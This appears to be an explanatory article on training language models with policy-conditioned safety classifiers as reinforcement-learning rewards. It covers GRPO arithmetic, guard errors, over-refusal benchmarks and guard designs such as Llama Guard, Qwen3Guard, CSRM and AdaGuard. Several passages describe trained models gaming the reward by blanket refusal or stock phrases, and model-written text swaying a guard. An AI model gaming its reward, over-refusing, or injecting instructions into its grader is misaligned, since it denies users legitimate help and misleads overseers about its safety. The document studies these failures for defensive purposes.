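# Using policy-conditioned safety classifiers as reinforcement learning rewards

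## What it means to train a model against a safety classifier

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels a prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models fine-tuned for this task. Companies built them to block unsafe messages between users and chatbots. A guard's label can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. A policy-conditioned guard takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, and its label should change when the policy changes.

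"Policy" has two unrelated meanings here, and papers often use both on the same page. Safety teams use it for a document about what a chatbot may and may not produce. Reinforcement learning researchers use it for the model being trained, because in their field a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and a language model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). From here on, *written policy* means the document and *trained model* means the model.

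### What a guard reads and returns

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety classifier from Meta whose input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with a plain description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells the user to steal one from a zoo. The classifier labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, and adds the number of the criminal planning category.

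The first word of that output is always "safe" or "unsafe", and each is a single token. A developer can therefore use the probability the guard assigned to that token, a score between 0 and 1, instead of the yes-or-no verdict.

Other guards return more information. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on context, and it also reports whether a response refuses the request. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its instruction includes safety policies, but the team trained it on more than 1.19 million samples to match a single written policy, so training runs that use it count as fixed-policy results. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that is closer to the policy-conditioned ideal because it takes any written policy along with the content, and returns a conclusion with its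 reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating.

### One training step

Suppose a training prompt is a question about how burglars get past a common door lock. The model being trained samples eight responses, called rollouts. The safety classifier labels each rollout as safe or unsafe, given the prompt, and a few lines of code convert the labels to rewards, such as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. In this example, six rollouts score 1 and two score 0.

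The usual way to learn from those numbers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the trained model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts with one another. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

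$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With six safe verdicts out of eight the mean is 0.75 and the (population) standard deviation 0.43. Each safe rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73. The update then maximises

$$\min\big[\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

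for each token, averaged first over the tokens of a rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over many prompts. Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout and a negative one lowers it. The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in a single update. All tokens share one advantage, so if a rollout has nine harmless sentences and one harmful one, the update pushes down all ten.

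The division by the standard deviation has side effects. The table gives the arithmetic for groups of eight.

| Guard's verdicts | Advantage of each safe rollout | Advantage of each unsafe rollout | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe, 4 unsafe | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 6 safe, 2 unsafe | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 7 safe, 1 unsafe | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 safe | 0 | – | 0 |

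*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because prompts on which the rollouts nearly all agree get more weight than their raw scores warrant. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and calls the nearly decided prompts the loudest in the formula. That overstates it a little, since the eight advantages in the 7–1 group add up to 5.3 in absolute size, against 8 in the even split. The evenly split prompt therefore still has more influence overall, but the lone dissenter in the 7–1 group has more influence than any single rollout in the even split. This matters more with a guard than with a mathematics checker, because the lone "unsafe" in a group of eight may be the guard's mistake, and the formula then pushes hardest against a harmless answer.

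Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by each rollout's length. In standard GRPO, that division makes the per-token penalty smaller for a long unsafe rollout than for a short one.

When the guard gives all eight rollouts the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. The Qwen team therefore sampled eight responses per prompt before its own safety run and discarded the prompts on which all eight came out safe or all eight unsafe. (That run used a relative of GRPO called Group Sequence Policy Optimization.)

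The last term in the objective, the KL penalty, penalizes the trained model for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift at each token. It divides the reference model's probability for the token by the trained model's, then subtracts the logarithm of that ratio and subtracts 1. The result is zero where the two models agree. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the result is about 0.19, which is then multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$ (0.04 in that paper).

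Whether to keep the KL penalty depends partly on the scorer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to that text. A rule that checks a final answer against the correct one doesn't have this limitation, so researchers who train on mathematics often turn the penalty off. A guard is a learned classifier, which is a reason to keep the penalty, but practice varies. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) reports a GRPO run without the KL penalty that used Qwen3Guard as the safety reward, with 64 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt.

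### How a verdict can be wrong

The training loop treats the guard's verdict as correct, but guards can err in two ways. A *false positive* is a harmless response that the guard labels unsafe, and a *miss* is a harmful response that it labels safe. A *confident miss* is a miss on which the guard's stated confidence is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. It flags 120, of which 80 are harmful and 40 are false positives. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 120, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. A second guard that flags only 72 of the harmful responses but has 26 false positives has the same F1. Used as rewards, the two guards would train a model differently, because a false positive discourages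 the model from giving a good answer, while a missed harmful response encourages it to give more like it.

F1 also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. On the prompts in Aegis, a public test set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0 when it counts as safe. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scores 68.8 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 81.3 when it counts as safe.

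*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a guard is well calibrated, about 90% of the responses it gives a 0.9 probability of being safe are safe. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by predicted probability, measures the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. smECE replaces the bins with a smooth curve, so the result does not depend on where the bin edges fall. Lower is better for both. A guard can have a good F1 but poor calibration, which matters when its probability is used as the reward.

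These terms describe the guard, whereas *over-refusal* means that the trained model refuses requests the written policy permits. Researchers commonly measure it with two public test sets.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that use vocabulary similar to that of unsafe prompts, along with 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, "kill a Python process" is contrasted with "kill a person". The contrasts catch a model that scores perfectly on the safe prompts by agreeing to everything. *XSTest* also distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

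*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) collects 80,000 safe prompts that models tend to refuse, in ten categories. It includes a subset of about 1,000 hard ones and adds 600 toxic prompts as a check. The researchers built it because XSTest had become too easy, with Llama 3 70B answering nearly all of its safe prompts properly. They reached this size by automating the work. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as borderline ones, and a majority vote of three others decided which were safe. The researchers estimate that nearly 2% of the prompts that pass such a vote could still be harmful, so a model that refuses a handful of them may be right.

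Neither set is based on a particular team's written policy. A children's education service may forbid a prompt that Röttger and colleagues consider safe, and the model is then correct to refuse it. The team has to remove such prompts before the score is of much use.

### Where the idea came from

Rule-conditioned rewards predate most of today's guard models. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow under 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Human raters tried to make the chatbot break one rule at a time and recorded whether it did. The team used those records to train a model that estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given dialogue. The reward combined the average of these estimates across the rules with a score for what raters preferred,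 and a KL penalty kept the chatbot from collapsing into one high-scoring reply. After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a language model's. Given two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, the model chose the less harmful response. About 183,000 such comparisons went into training a preference model, which supplied the reward. The principles shaped the labels but were not an input to the preference model, so changing a principle meant generating new comparisons and training a new preference model.

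In December 2023, Llama Guard put the rules back into the scorer's input, but it used the scores for filtering rather than training. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used written rules in training, as described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They split a long written policy into small yes-or-no statements ("the response contains a short apology"), had a language model grade each one, and added a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness score during reinforcement learning. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's prompts. The method's main result was an F1 of 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human safety labels. This F1 combines how often the trained model avoids unsafe content with how often it avoids over-refusal, so it is different from the classifier F1 defined above.

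OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) described the training of its o-series reasoning models, in which the reward model is given the text of the safety specification when it scores a response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) described the company's later method for GPT-5, which also gives the reward model the specification text and grades each response against the specification for its category of risk.

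### From filter to reward

Reusing an existing safety classifier saves a team from collecting preference labels. Mu and colleagues note that human safety data is expensive and becomes outdated as guidelines change, and that annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. When judging replies to messages about self-harm, some of their annotators favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country.

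Verdicts can also be cheap. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained single-turn chat models with GRPO, using a safety judge's probabilities as the reward instead of training a reward model. It puts the cost of the judge calls for one run at $1.60 to $2.20. A guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict costs more, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and use a lot of compute.

The third attraction, specific to policy-conditioned guards, is that a team can change the standard by editing text. A conventional classifier never sees the written policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so it must be retrained after each revision. However, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model trained against the guard also needs another round of training before a policy edit changes its behaviour.

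Most published safety training runs with guards have not tested this advantage, because the guard applied one fixed written policy throughout. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) is one of the few exceptions. It presents a model that takes safety rules written in plain language and returns a graded score. The paper contrasts this model, which was built from the start for use in the training loop, with guards that work as standalone judges or filters.

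A safety classifier's errors have different effects when it is used as a filter and when it is used as a reward. A filter scores content that it did not shape. If it misses about 2% of the harmful responses that reach it today, it will probably miss a similar share tomorrow, because the traffic will look much like today's. Attackers do probe filters, but the chatbot behind the filter does not learn from their successes. A reward changes the content it will score next, because after each batch the trained model shifts toward whatever scored well, including responses that the classifier scored well by mistake. With 64 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt, the classifier gives 512 verdicts per batch and about half a million over a thousand batches.

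The advantage formula makes this worse on the hardest prompts. If all eight rollouts are harmful and the guard catches seven, the one it misses receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with 0-or-1 scores. Training can therefore make a style of harmful answer common even if it was rare before, perhaps too rare to appear in any test of the guard. The KL penalty slows this change but doesn't correct the guard's error.

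A model can also score well with the classifier in harmless but unwanted ways, such as refusing every request or learning phrases that the classifier rates highly. *Constitutional AI* reports that over-trained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

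## How a guard takes a written policy as input

A guard receives a written policy as ordinary text in its prompt. Any language model will accept a policy this way, but the verdict depends on the policy only if the guard learned to use it in training. Guards with nearly identical input formats differ widely in how much their verdicts depend on the policy.

### The parts of the input

Take a hardware shop whose chatbot answers questions about home repair. Its written policy has three categories, each with a guideline on what is forbidden and what is allowed:

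- O1, Break-ins. Forbidden: instructions for opening a lock, safe or vehicle that belongs to someone else. Allowed: explaining how locks fail, helping people with their own locks, recommending stronger ones.
- O2, Electrical work. Forbidden: instructions for work inside the main fuse box. Allowed: changing a bulb, socket or switch with the power off.
- O3, Personal details. Forbidden: the home address or private phone number of a named person. Allowed: contact details of businesses.

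The guard's input then has five parts.

| Part | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the chatbot's last reply breaks the written policy |
| Categories and guidelines | O1 to O3, as above |
| Conversation | The user asks how burglars get past a common front-door lock |
| Response to judge | The chatbot explains that burglars often snap a cheap lock cylinder where it sticks out of the door, and recommends a reinforced one that sits flush |
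| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the broken categories on the second |

Only O1 is relevant to this reply. It forbids instructions for opening someone else's lock but allows explanations of how locks fail. The reply names a weak point without giving steps, so the right verdict is "safe". If the shop rewrote O1 to forbid any description of how burglars defeat locks, the right verdict for the same reply would be "unsafe, O1", and in a training run the reward would drop from 1 to 0. If the shop deleted O1, the right verdict would be "safe" again, because the guard should apply only the categories in its input.

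Real guidelines can be much more specific. Under Llama Guard's written policy, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is unsafe unless it links to health resources, even if it is supportive. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reprints several policies from the CoSApien test set, each for a different kind of organisation. The game developer's policy allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The film producer's policy allows plots about fraud as long as the story shows the culprits facing legal consequences, so a guard can't judge an early scene without seeing the ending.

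Where the policy and the record under review sit in the prompt also matters. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of guards that check the actions of AI agents. These guards take the written policy in the system instruction, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator. The record goes into a separate region marked as untrusted, and the guard treats any instruction inside it as evidence rather than as a command. This precaution is sensible when the guard supplies a reward, because the model being trained writes the text in that region and might by chance produce phrases that sway the guard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models includes a chat test in which a user message tries to make the model break a rule in the system message. The larger model scored 0.73 out of 1 and the smaller one 0.51. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models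 for chat, and the test did not involve classification, but the scores are low enough that a team should try such attacks on its own guard prompt.

Guards also differ in how much detail their output gives about broken rules. DynaGuard (Hoover et al., 2026) gives a single PASS or FAIL for the whole policy, while AdaGuard lists the broken rules in the order they appear in the policy. Llama Guard lists the broken categories. To get a separate score for each category, a developer can send it the same conversation once per category, with only that category in the prompt, and use the probability of the first token as the score.

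### Guards trained on one written policy

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard have a slot for a written policy, but each was trained with only one policy in it. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under six harm categories and used three quarters of them for fine-tuning. The wording of the guidelines did not vary, so the model could learn to classify the examples without relying much on it. The researchers still report some success with new written policies. They suggest putting the new category names and descriptions in the prompt, or adding two to four examples per category, including safe examples that resemble violations.

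Qwen3Guard has nine categories of its own, one of which (attempts to jailbreak the chatbot) applies only to user messages. It handles differences between written policies mainly through its third label, "controversial". People had labelled few examples of this kind, so the Qwen team derived the label from disagreement between models, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes:

1. The team split the training data into two halves.
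2. On the first half it trained two labellers, using two different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one labeller flagged more borderline content than the other.
3. Both labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the example became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining label errors.

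Qwen3Guard counts "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so a team using it as a reward can choose between two standards. Neither covers the hardware shop's rule about fuse boxes, and pasting the rule into the prompt is unlikely to help. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard custom rules as context and note that it still applied its own categories.

### Guards that accept a developer's own policy

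Developers can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The training therefore covered how to get from a written policy to a verdict. A developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and read the reasoning to see why the model gave its verdict.

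That reasoning is useful for finding ambiguous guidelines, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI did not train it directly and warns that it can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy in the prompt.

OpenAI also tested the models with several policies in one prompt, counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are, since a guard that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 44% of the time. But when the verdicts are used as a reward, a wrong verdict on one policy can reverse the score, so sending one policy per call is safer when the budget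 allows it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning, with 4 billion parameters, also accepts a custom policy and lets users turn reasoning on or off. According to *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, reasoning improves its performance on complex or novel policies, and turning it off gives faster verdicts. NVIDIA has since merged this ability into a guard that also handles images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists the written policy as an optional input, alongside the prompt, the response and an image.

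DynaGuard and AdaGuard also belong in this group. Unlike the others, AdaGuard usually judges a record of an agent's work, including user requests, tool calls and results. A failed tool call can break a rule against attempting an operation but comply with a rule against completing it.

### A reward model conditioned on the policy

The third design is the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, and returns a label and a score between 0 and 1 without written reasoning.

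*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* argues for a separate design because ordinary guards put nearly all the probability on one label, while guards that reason first can give scores that are too flat or too confident. Either way, two responses that differ in severity may get almost the same reward. The researchers therefore built their training data to produce a score that falls gradually as a violation gets worse or as the guideline gets stricter.

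### Teaching a guard to use the text

An experiment in *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on one fixed policy can reduce a model's existing ability to apply the policy in its prompt. Qwen3-8B, a general model, named the right category 76.5% of the time on test sets with unfamiliar category lists. After reinforcement learning with RSafe, an existing method whose prompt always contains the same policies, it did so 18.5% of the time. The figure was 72.2% when the researchers instead varied the policies in the prompt but kept RSafe's procedure and rewards. The varied policies came from 19 category lists with 167 policies in total, and each prompt showed a sample that included the correct category. Part of the gap between the two training methods may come from the new prompt's explicit request for a category. Accuracy on the plain safe-or-unsafe question was about 92%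 to 93% in all three cases, so measuring only that would not have revealed the loss.

Llama Guard's training varied the policy more simply, by removing categories from the prompt. In some examples, Inan and colleagues dropped a random number of categories that the content did not violate and kept the label. In others, they dropped every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. Under the hardware shop's policy, a reply explaining how to rewire a fuse box would be labelled "unsafe, O2" in one example and "safe" in another that lacked O2.

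This teaches the guard not to apply categories that are missing from the policy. However, it can only change labels from unsafe to safe. The guard gets no training examples in which an added restriction makes previously safe content unsafe.

CSRM's training works in both directions. For each conversation, a reasoning model proposes two new categories. One, written $p^+$, would make the response unsafe. The other, $p^-$, covers the same kind of content but permits the response. For the reply about lock cylinders, $p^+$ might forbid descriptions of burglary techniques, and $p^-$ might be a category on home security that allows warnings about weak locks. The researchers then drop some of the original categories at random, insert $p^+$, $p^-$, both or neither, and compute the new label:

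$$y'=\begin{cases}\text{unsafe} & \text{if the new policy contains } p^+ \text{ or an original category that the response violates}\\ \text{safe} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, $p^-$ never changes a label by itself, so a response stays "unsafe" if the policy still contains a category it violates. The permissive category is a distractor that stops the model from flagging a response merely because some category mentions its topic.

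The researchers applied this to conversations from two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and obtained 260,000 training examples without new human labels. Leaving the step out lowered F1 on CoSApien from 0.946 to 0.815, a drop too large to explain by the test set's small size of 200 prompts. F1 also fell from 0.758 to 0.692 on DynaBench, a test set of conversations with custom rules that was published with DynaGuard.

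Another approach is to edit the rules. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Ant Group guard for text and images, widens or narrows existing rules, adds exemptions or changes how much evidence a violation needs. It then relabels the same content under the edited rules. It also presents the policy in many forms, such as the full list, a single rule, titles only or a paraphrase, so that the guard cannot rely on a familiar layout.

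Feng and colleagues did something similar for AdaGuard and called the results policy counterfactuals. The record of the agent's actions stays fixed while a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the written policy changes. They paired these with behavioural counterfactuals, in which the policy stays fixed and a fact in the record changes, such as whether the user had authorised the action. They also reordered rules, renamed them or added relevant rules that the agent had not broken. The training set has 10,939 examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules.

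After supervised training on these examples, AdaGuard was itself trained with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for a fully correct list of broken rules, slightly less for the right rules in the wrong order, and −1 for an unreadable answer. The reward for any other answer depends on how much it overlaps with the correct list. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5, the reward is about 0.33 when the guard reports only rule 2 and −0.5 when it reports no violation.

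AdaGuard is a useful comparison because Feng and colleagues built it from Qwen3Guard's weights. The table gives results in percent for the 8-billion-parameter versions on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, a test set Feng and colleagues made.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety accuracy | AdaptiveSafety recall | DynaBench accuracy | DynaBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 58.9 | 26.2 | 51.9 | 2.3 |
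| DynaGuard | 64.1 | 73.0 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| AdaGuard | 89.5 | 82.2 | 76.8 | 74.9 |

About half the examples in each test are violations, so a guard that always answered "safe" would score about 50% accuracy. Qwen3Guard does little better than that on DynaBench, where most violations concern custom rules outside its categories. Training on roughly 11,000 examples with varied policies was enough to improve on this. Each specialised guard does best on the test that its own developers built, which suggests that the style of the policies in the training data matters as well as their variety. AdaGuard identified exactly which rules were broken in 77.1% of AdaptiveSafety cases.

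Most of the gain came from the supervised stage. The 8-billion-parameter model already scored 88.4% on AdaptiveSafety before reinforcement learning, and the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 89.9% to 89.3% after it. These are single runs, and the two stages used slightly different evaluation code, so differences of about a point mean little. Missed violations matter more to a team choosing a reward, and AdaGuard failed to flag nearly 18% of violations even on its own benchmark.

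### CSRM's strictness pairs

Adding and removing categories gives the model clear cases, in which a rule is either present or absent. Developers also make finer changes, such as forbidding severe violence but allowing fist fights. CSRM's second kind of training data pairs a stricter guideline with a looser one for the same category.

To build pairs of guidelines, a language model first lists subcategories of a topic such as violence and ranks them from most to least severe. It then writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe subcategory, the second forbids the two most severe, and so on. Six subcategories give five guidelines, which can be paired in ten ways.

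The language model doesn't always follow its instructions. For example, it may add an extra prohibition to a lenient guideline. The researchers found that guidelines meant to be stricter did not always catch more unsafe conversations, so they tested each pair before using it. They took conversations that are unsafe under the category's standard guideline and had a safety classifier label each one under both the lenient and the strict version. Let $n$ be the number labeled unsafe under the lenient guideline, and $k$ the number of those also labeled unsafe under the strict one. If the strict guideline is stricter as intended, $k$ should equal $n$ or be very close to it.

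The share $k/n$ alone would be misleading, since 5 out of 5 is weak evidence. The researchers therefore used the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, the lowest true share that is still plausible given the counts, at 95% confidence. They kept a pair only if

$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(0.05;\ k,\ n-k+1)>0.95,$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. When $k=n$, the bound is simply $0.05^{1/n}$. Some examples show how demanding this is.

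| Unsafe under the lenient guideline ($n$) | Also unsafe under the strict one ($k$) | Share | Lower bound | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 0.928 | No |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 0.951 | Yes |
| 80 | 79 | 98.8% | 0.942 | No |
| 100 | 99 | 99.0% | 0.953 | Yes |
| 200 | 196 | 98.0% | 0.955 | Yes |

A pair needs at least 59 conversations to pass, even with no exceptions. The researchers sampled up to 200 conversations per category from BeaverTails and up to 100 from WildGuardMix. A very lenient guideline, which forbids only the worst subcategory, may flag fewer than 59 of the sampled conversations, in which case none of its pairs can pass. The filter therefore probably leaves the model with fewer examples involving very lenient guidelines.

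The filter checks that the strict guideline catches nearly everything the lenient one does, but not that it catches anything more, so two guidelines with the same meaning would pass. It also depends on how the classifier interprets the text. When two of the researchers checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand, the intended order held in 85%. That is good for automatically generated data but leaves a fair amount of noise.

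Training combines two losses. The classification loss is the usual one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}=-\log P(\text{correct label}),$$

where the probability of "safe" adds up a few spellings of the word, such as with and without a capital letter. The second loss uses the pairs. The researchers insert each guideline into an otherwise identical policy and score the same response under both. With $s$ as the log-odds of "safe", the loss is

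$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rm}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{lenient}}-s_{\text{strict}}-m\big),\qquad s=\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is a margin. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the model to prefer responses under stricter rules. This looks like a slip, because the trained model's average score for violent responses is −1.38 when the policy forbids violence and +3.62 when it allows it.)

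Suppose the model gives a response a 0.8 probability of being safe under the lenient guideline and 0.3 under the strict one. The loss is 0.10. If the model ignores the guideline, both probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If it swaps the two probabilities, the loss is 2.34. The two inputs differ only in the guideline, so the model can get the loss below 0.69 only by using the guideline's text.

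Raising the margin $m$ lowered F1 on CoSApien in a smaller version of CSRM, from 0.890 with $m=0$ to 0.842 with $m=0.5$ and 0.757 with $m=1$. The researchers explain that the filter ranks two guidelines but doesn't measure the distance between them, so a fixed margin requires a gap that may not exist. They used $m=0$ for their main results.

These pairs compare two guidelines for one response, whereas GRPO needs comparisons of several responses under one guideline. CSRM's training mix also includes 83,000 examples from Safe-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared the safety of paired responses to the same prompt. A team copying the method should keep some response comparisons of this kind.

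### Long policies

A company's full content rules can run to dozens of pages. Many policies in DynaBench exceed the 8,192-token context window of CSRM's base model, so the researchers split each policy into entries and used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to pick the 20 most relevant to the conversation. They put those entries back in their original order and scored the response against them. Even the top 10 entries included the rule that mattered in more than 90% of cases.

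This compromise is reasonable for a filter but has two drawbacks for a reward. Keyword search depends on shared words, so it may not retrieve a rule that a response breaks in unusual vocabulary. The guard will then correctly find that the response breaks none of the rules in the guard's prompt. The search also depends on the text of the response, so the guard could judge the eight rollouts for one prompt against eight different selections of rules, while GRPO's comparison assumes a common standard. Selecting the rules once per prompt, from the user's message, would avoid the second problem but not the first, and it could miss rules that become relevant only because of a response.

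The alternative is a guard that can take the whole policy. AdaGuard accepted up to 100 rules, and its accuracy on policies of 51 to 100 rules was 88.4%, close to its overall figure. Feng and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens for the prompt and recorded no truncation. They also tested Laya, a small decision model with a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the version. Its software cut off part of the input in every AdaptiveSafety example, and accuracy was 52% to 54%. The software still returned answers, so a team should check the length of its prompts before training.

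### The cost of reasoning

Li and colleagues counted the words that different guards write per verdict. Llama Guard 3 averaged 1.3 words, and GuardReasoner, which always writes an explanation, averaged 211. Their own guard, GSPR, was trained with rewards for the right category as well as the right verdict, and it wrote 34 or 78 words depending on the base model. Without the category reward, one version wrote 1,374 words per verdict. A reasoning guard therefore doesn't need long explanations, but training can easily produce them.

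SingGuard runs the same model in three modes, which gives a direct measure of what the extra text adds. The fast mode answers immediately. The slow mode goes through the rules one by one and decides whether each applies. The hybrid mode starts with a one-word verdict and continues to the full reasoning only if its confidence in that word is below a threshold. The accuracy figures are for content whose policy changes at run time. The last column gives the time for 512 verdicts, the size of the training batch described earlier, assuming the guard handles them one after another.

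| Mode | Seconds per verdict | Accuracy under changed rules | Time for 512 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 72.0% | 4 minutes |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 73.8% | 6 minutes |
| Slow | 7.28 | 74.2% | 62 minutes |

In practice a team would run many verdicts in parallel, but the slow mode would still use about 17 times as much computing time as the fast mode to gain two points of accuracy. The hybrid mode gets most of that gain with about 1.5 times the computing time of the fast mode.

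OpenAI does something similar in its own products, where small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

A two-stage guard needs more care as a reward than as a filter. If some rollouts in a group get a quick verdict and others a reasoned one, their rewards may differ because of how they were judged. Which verdict a rollout gets depends on the guard's confidence, which Bai and colleagues warn may be poorly calibrated on content unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such content, and a confident error on it would never reach the slower check.

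## Checking that the guard follows the policy it is given

Before training a model against a guard, a team should check how much the guard's verdicts depend on the written policy. The team can do this by keeping each response fixed, changing the policy, and seeing whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should. The test needs a few hundred responses and no training.

### The policy-swap test

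Suppose the hardware shop's chatbot has explained, step by step, how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The reply breaks only O1, the rule on break-ins. The guard judges the reply under three versions of the policy.

| Version | What the team does to O1 | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Keeps it | Unsafe |
| Removed | Deletes it, leaving O2 and O3 | Safe |
| Allowed | Replaces it with a rule that permits such instructions | Safe |

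The last two versions have the same correct answer, but the one with the rule removed is harder than the one that explicitly allows the content. When the rule is removed, the guard has to ignore a standard it probably learned in training, without any instruction in the policy to do so.

The test also needs replies whose correct verdict stays the same when the policy is edited. For example, a reply that reveals someone's home address breaks O3 under all three versions. If the guard's verdict on that reply changes, the guard is responding to the presence of an edit rather than its content. *SingGuard* describes training data with all four possible outcomes of an edit (unsafe to safe, safe to unsafe, still safe, and still unsafe), and a test set should include all four too.

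Some edits to the policy should be small. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents' actions, reports a case where an agent asks to keep analytics data for 90 days and an edit cuts the policy's maximum from 90 days to 30. The guard's safe-or-unsafe verdict correctly changed to unsafe, but its separate choice between "compliant" and "violation" stayed at compliant. A team should therefore test the exact output it plans to use as the reward.

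The results are best scored in pairs, with a pair counted as correct only if the guard is right under both policies. If half the correct verdicts are "unsafe", a guard that flags everything has a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67, but it fails every pair in which the verdict should change.

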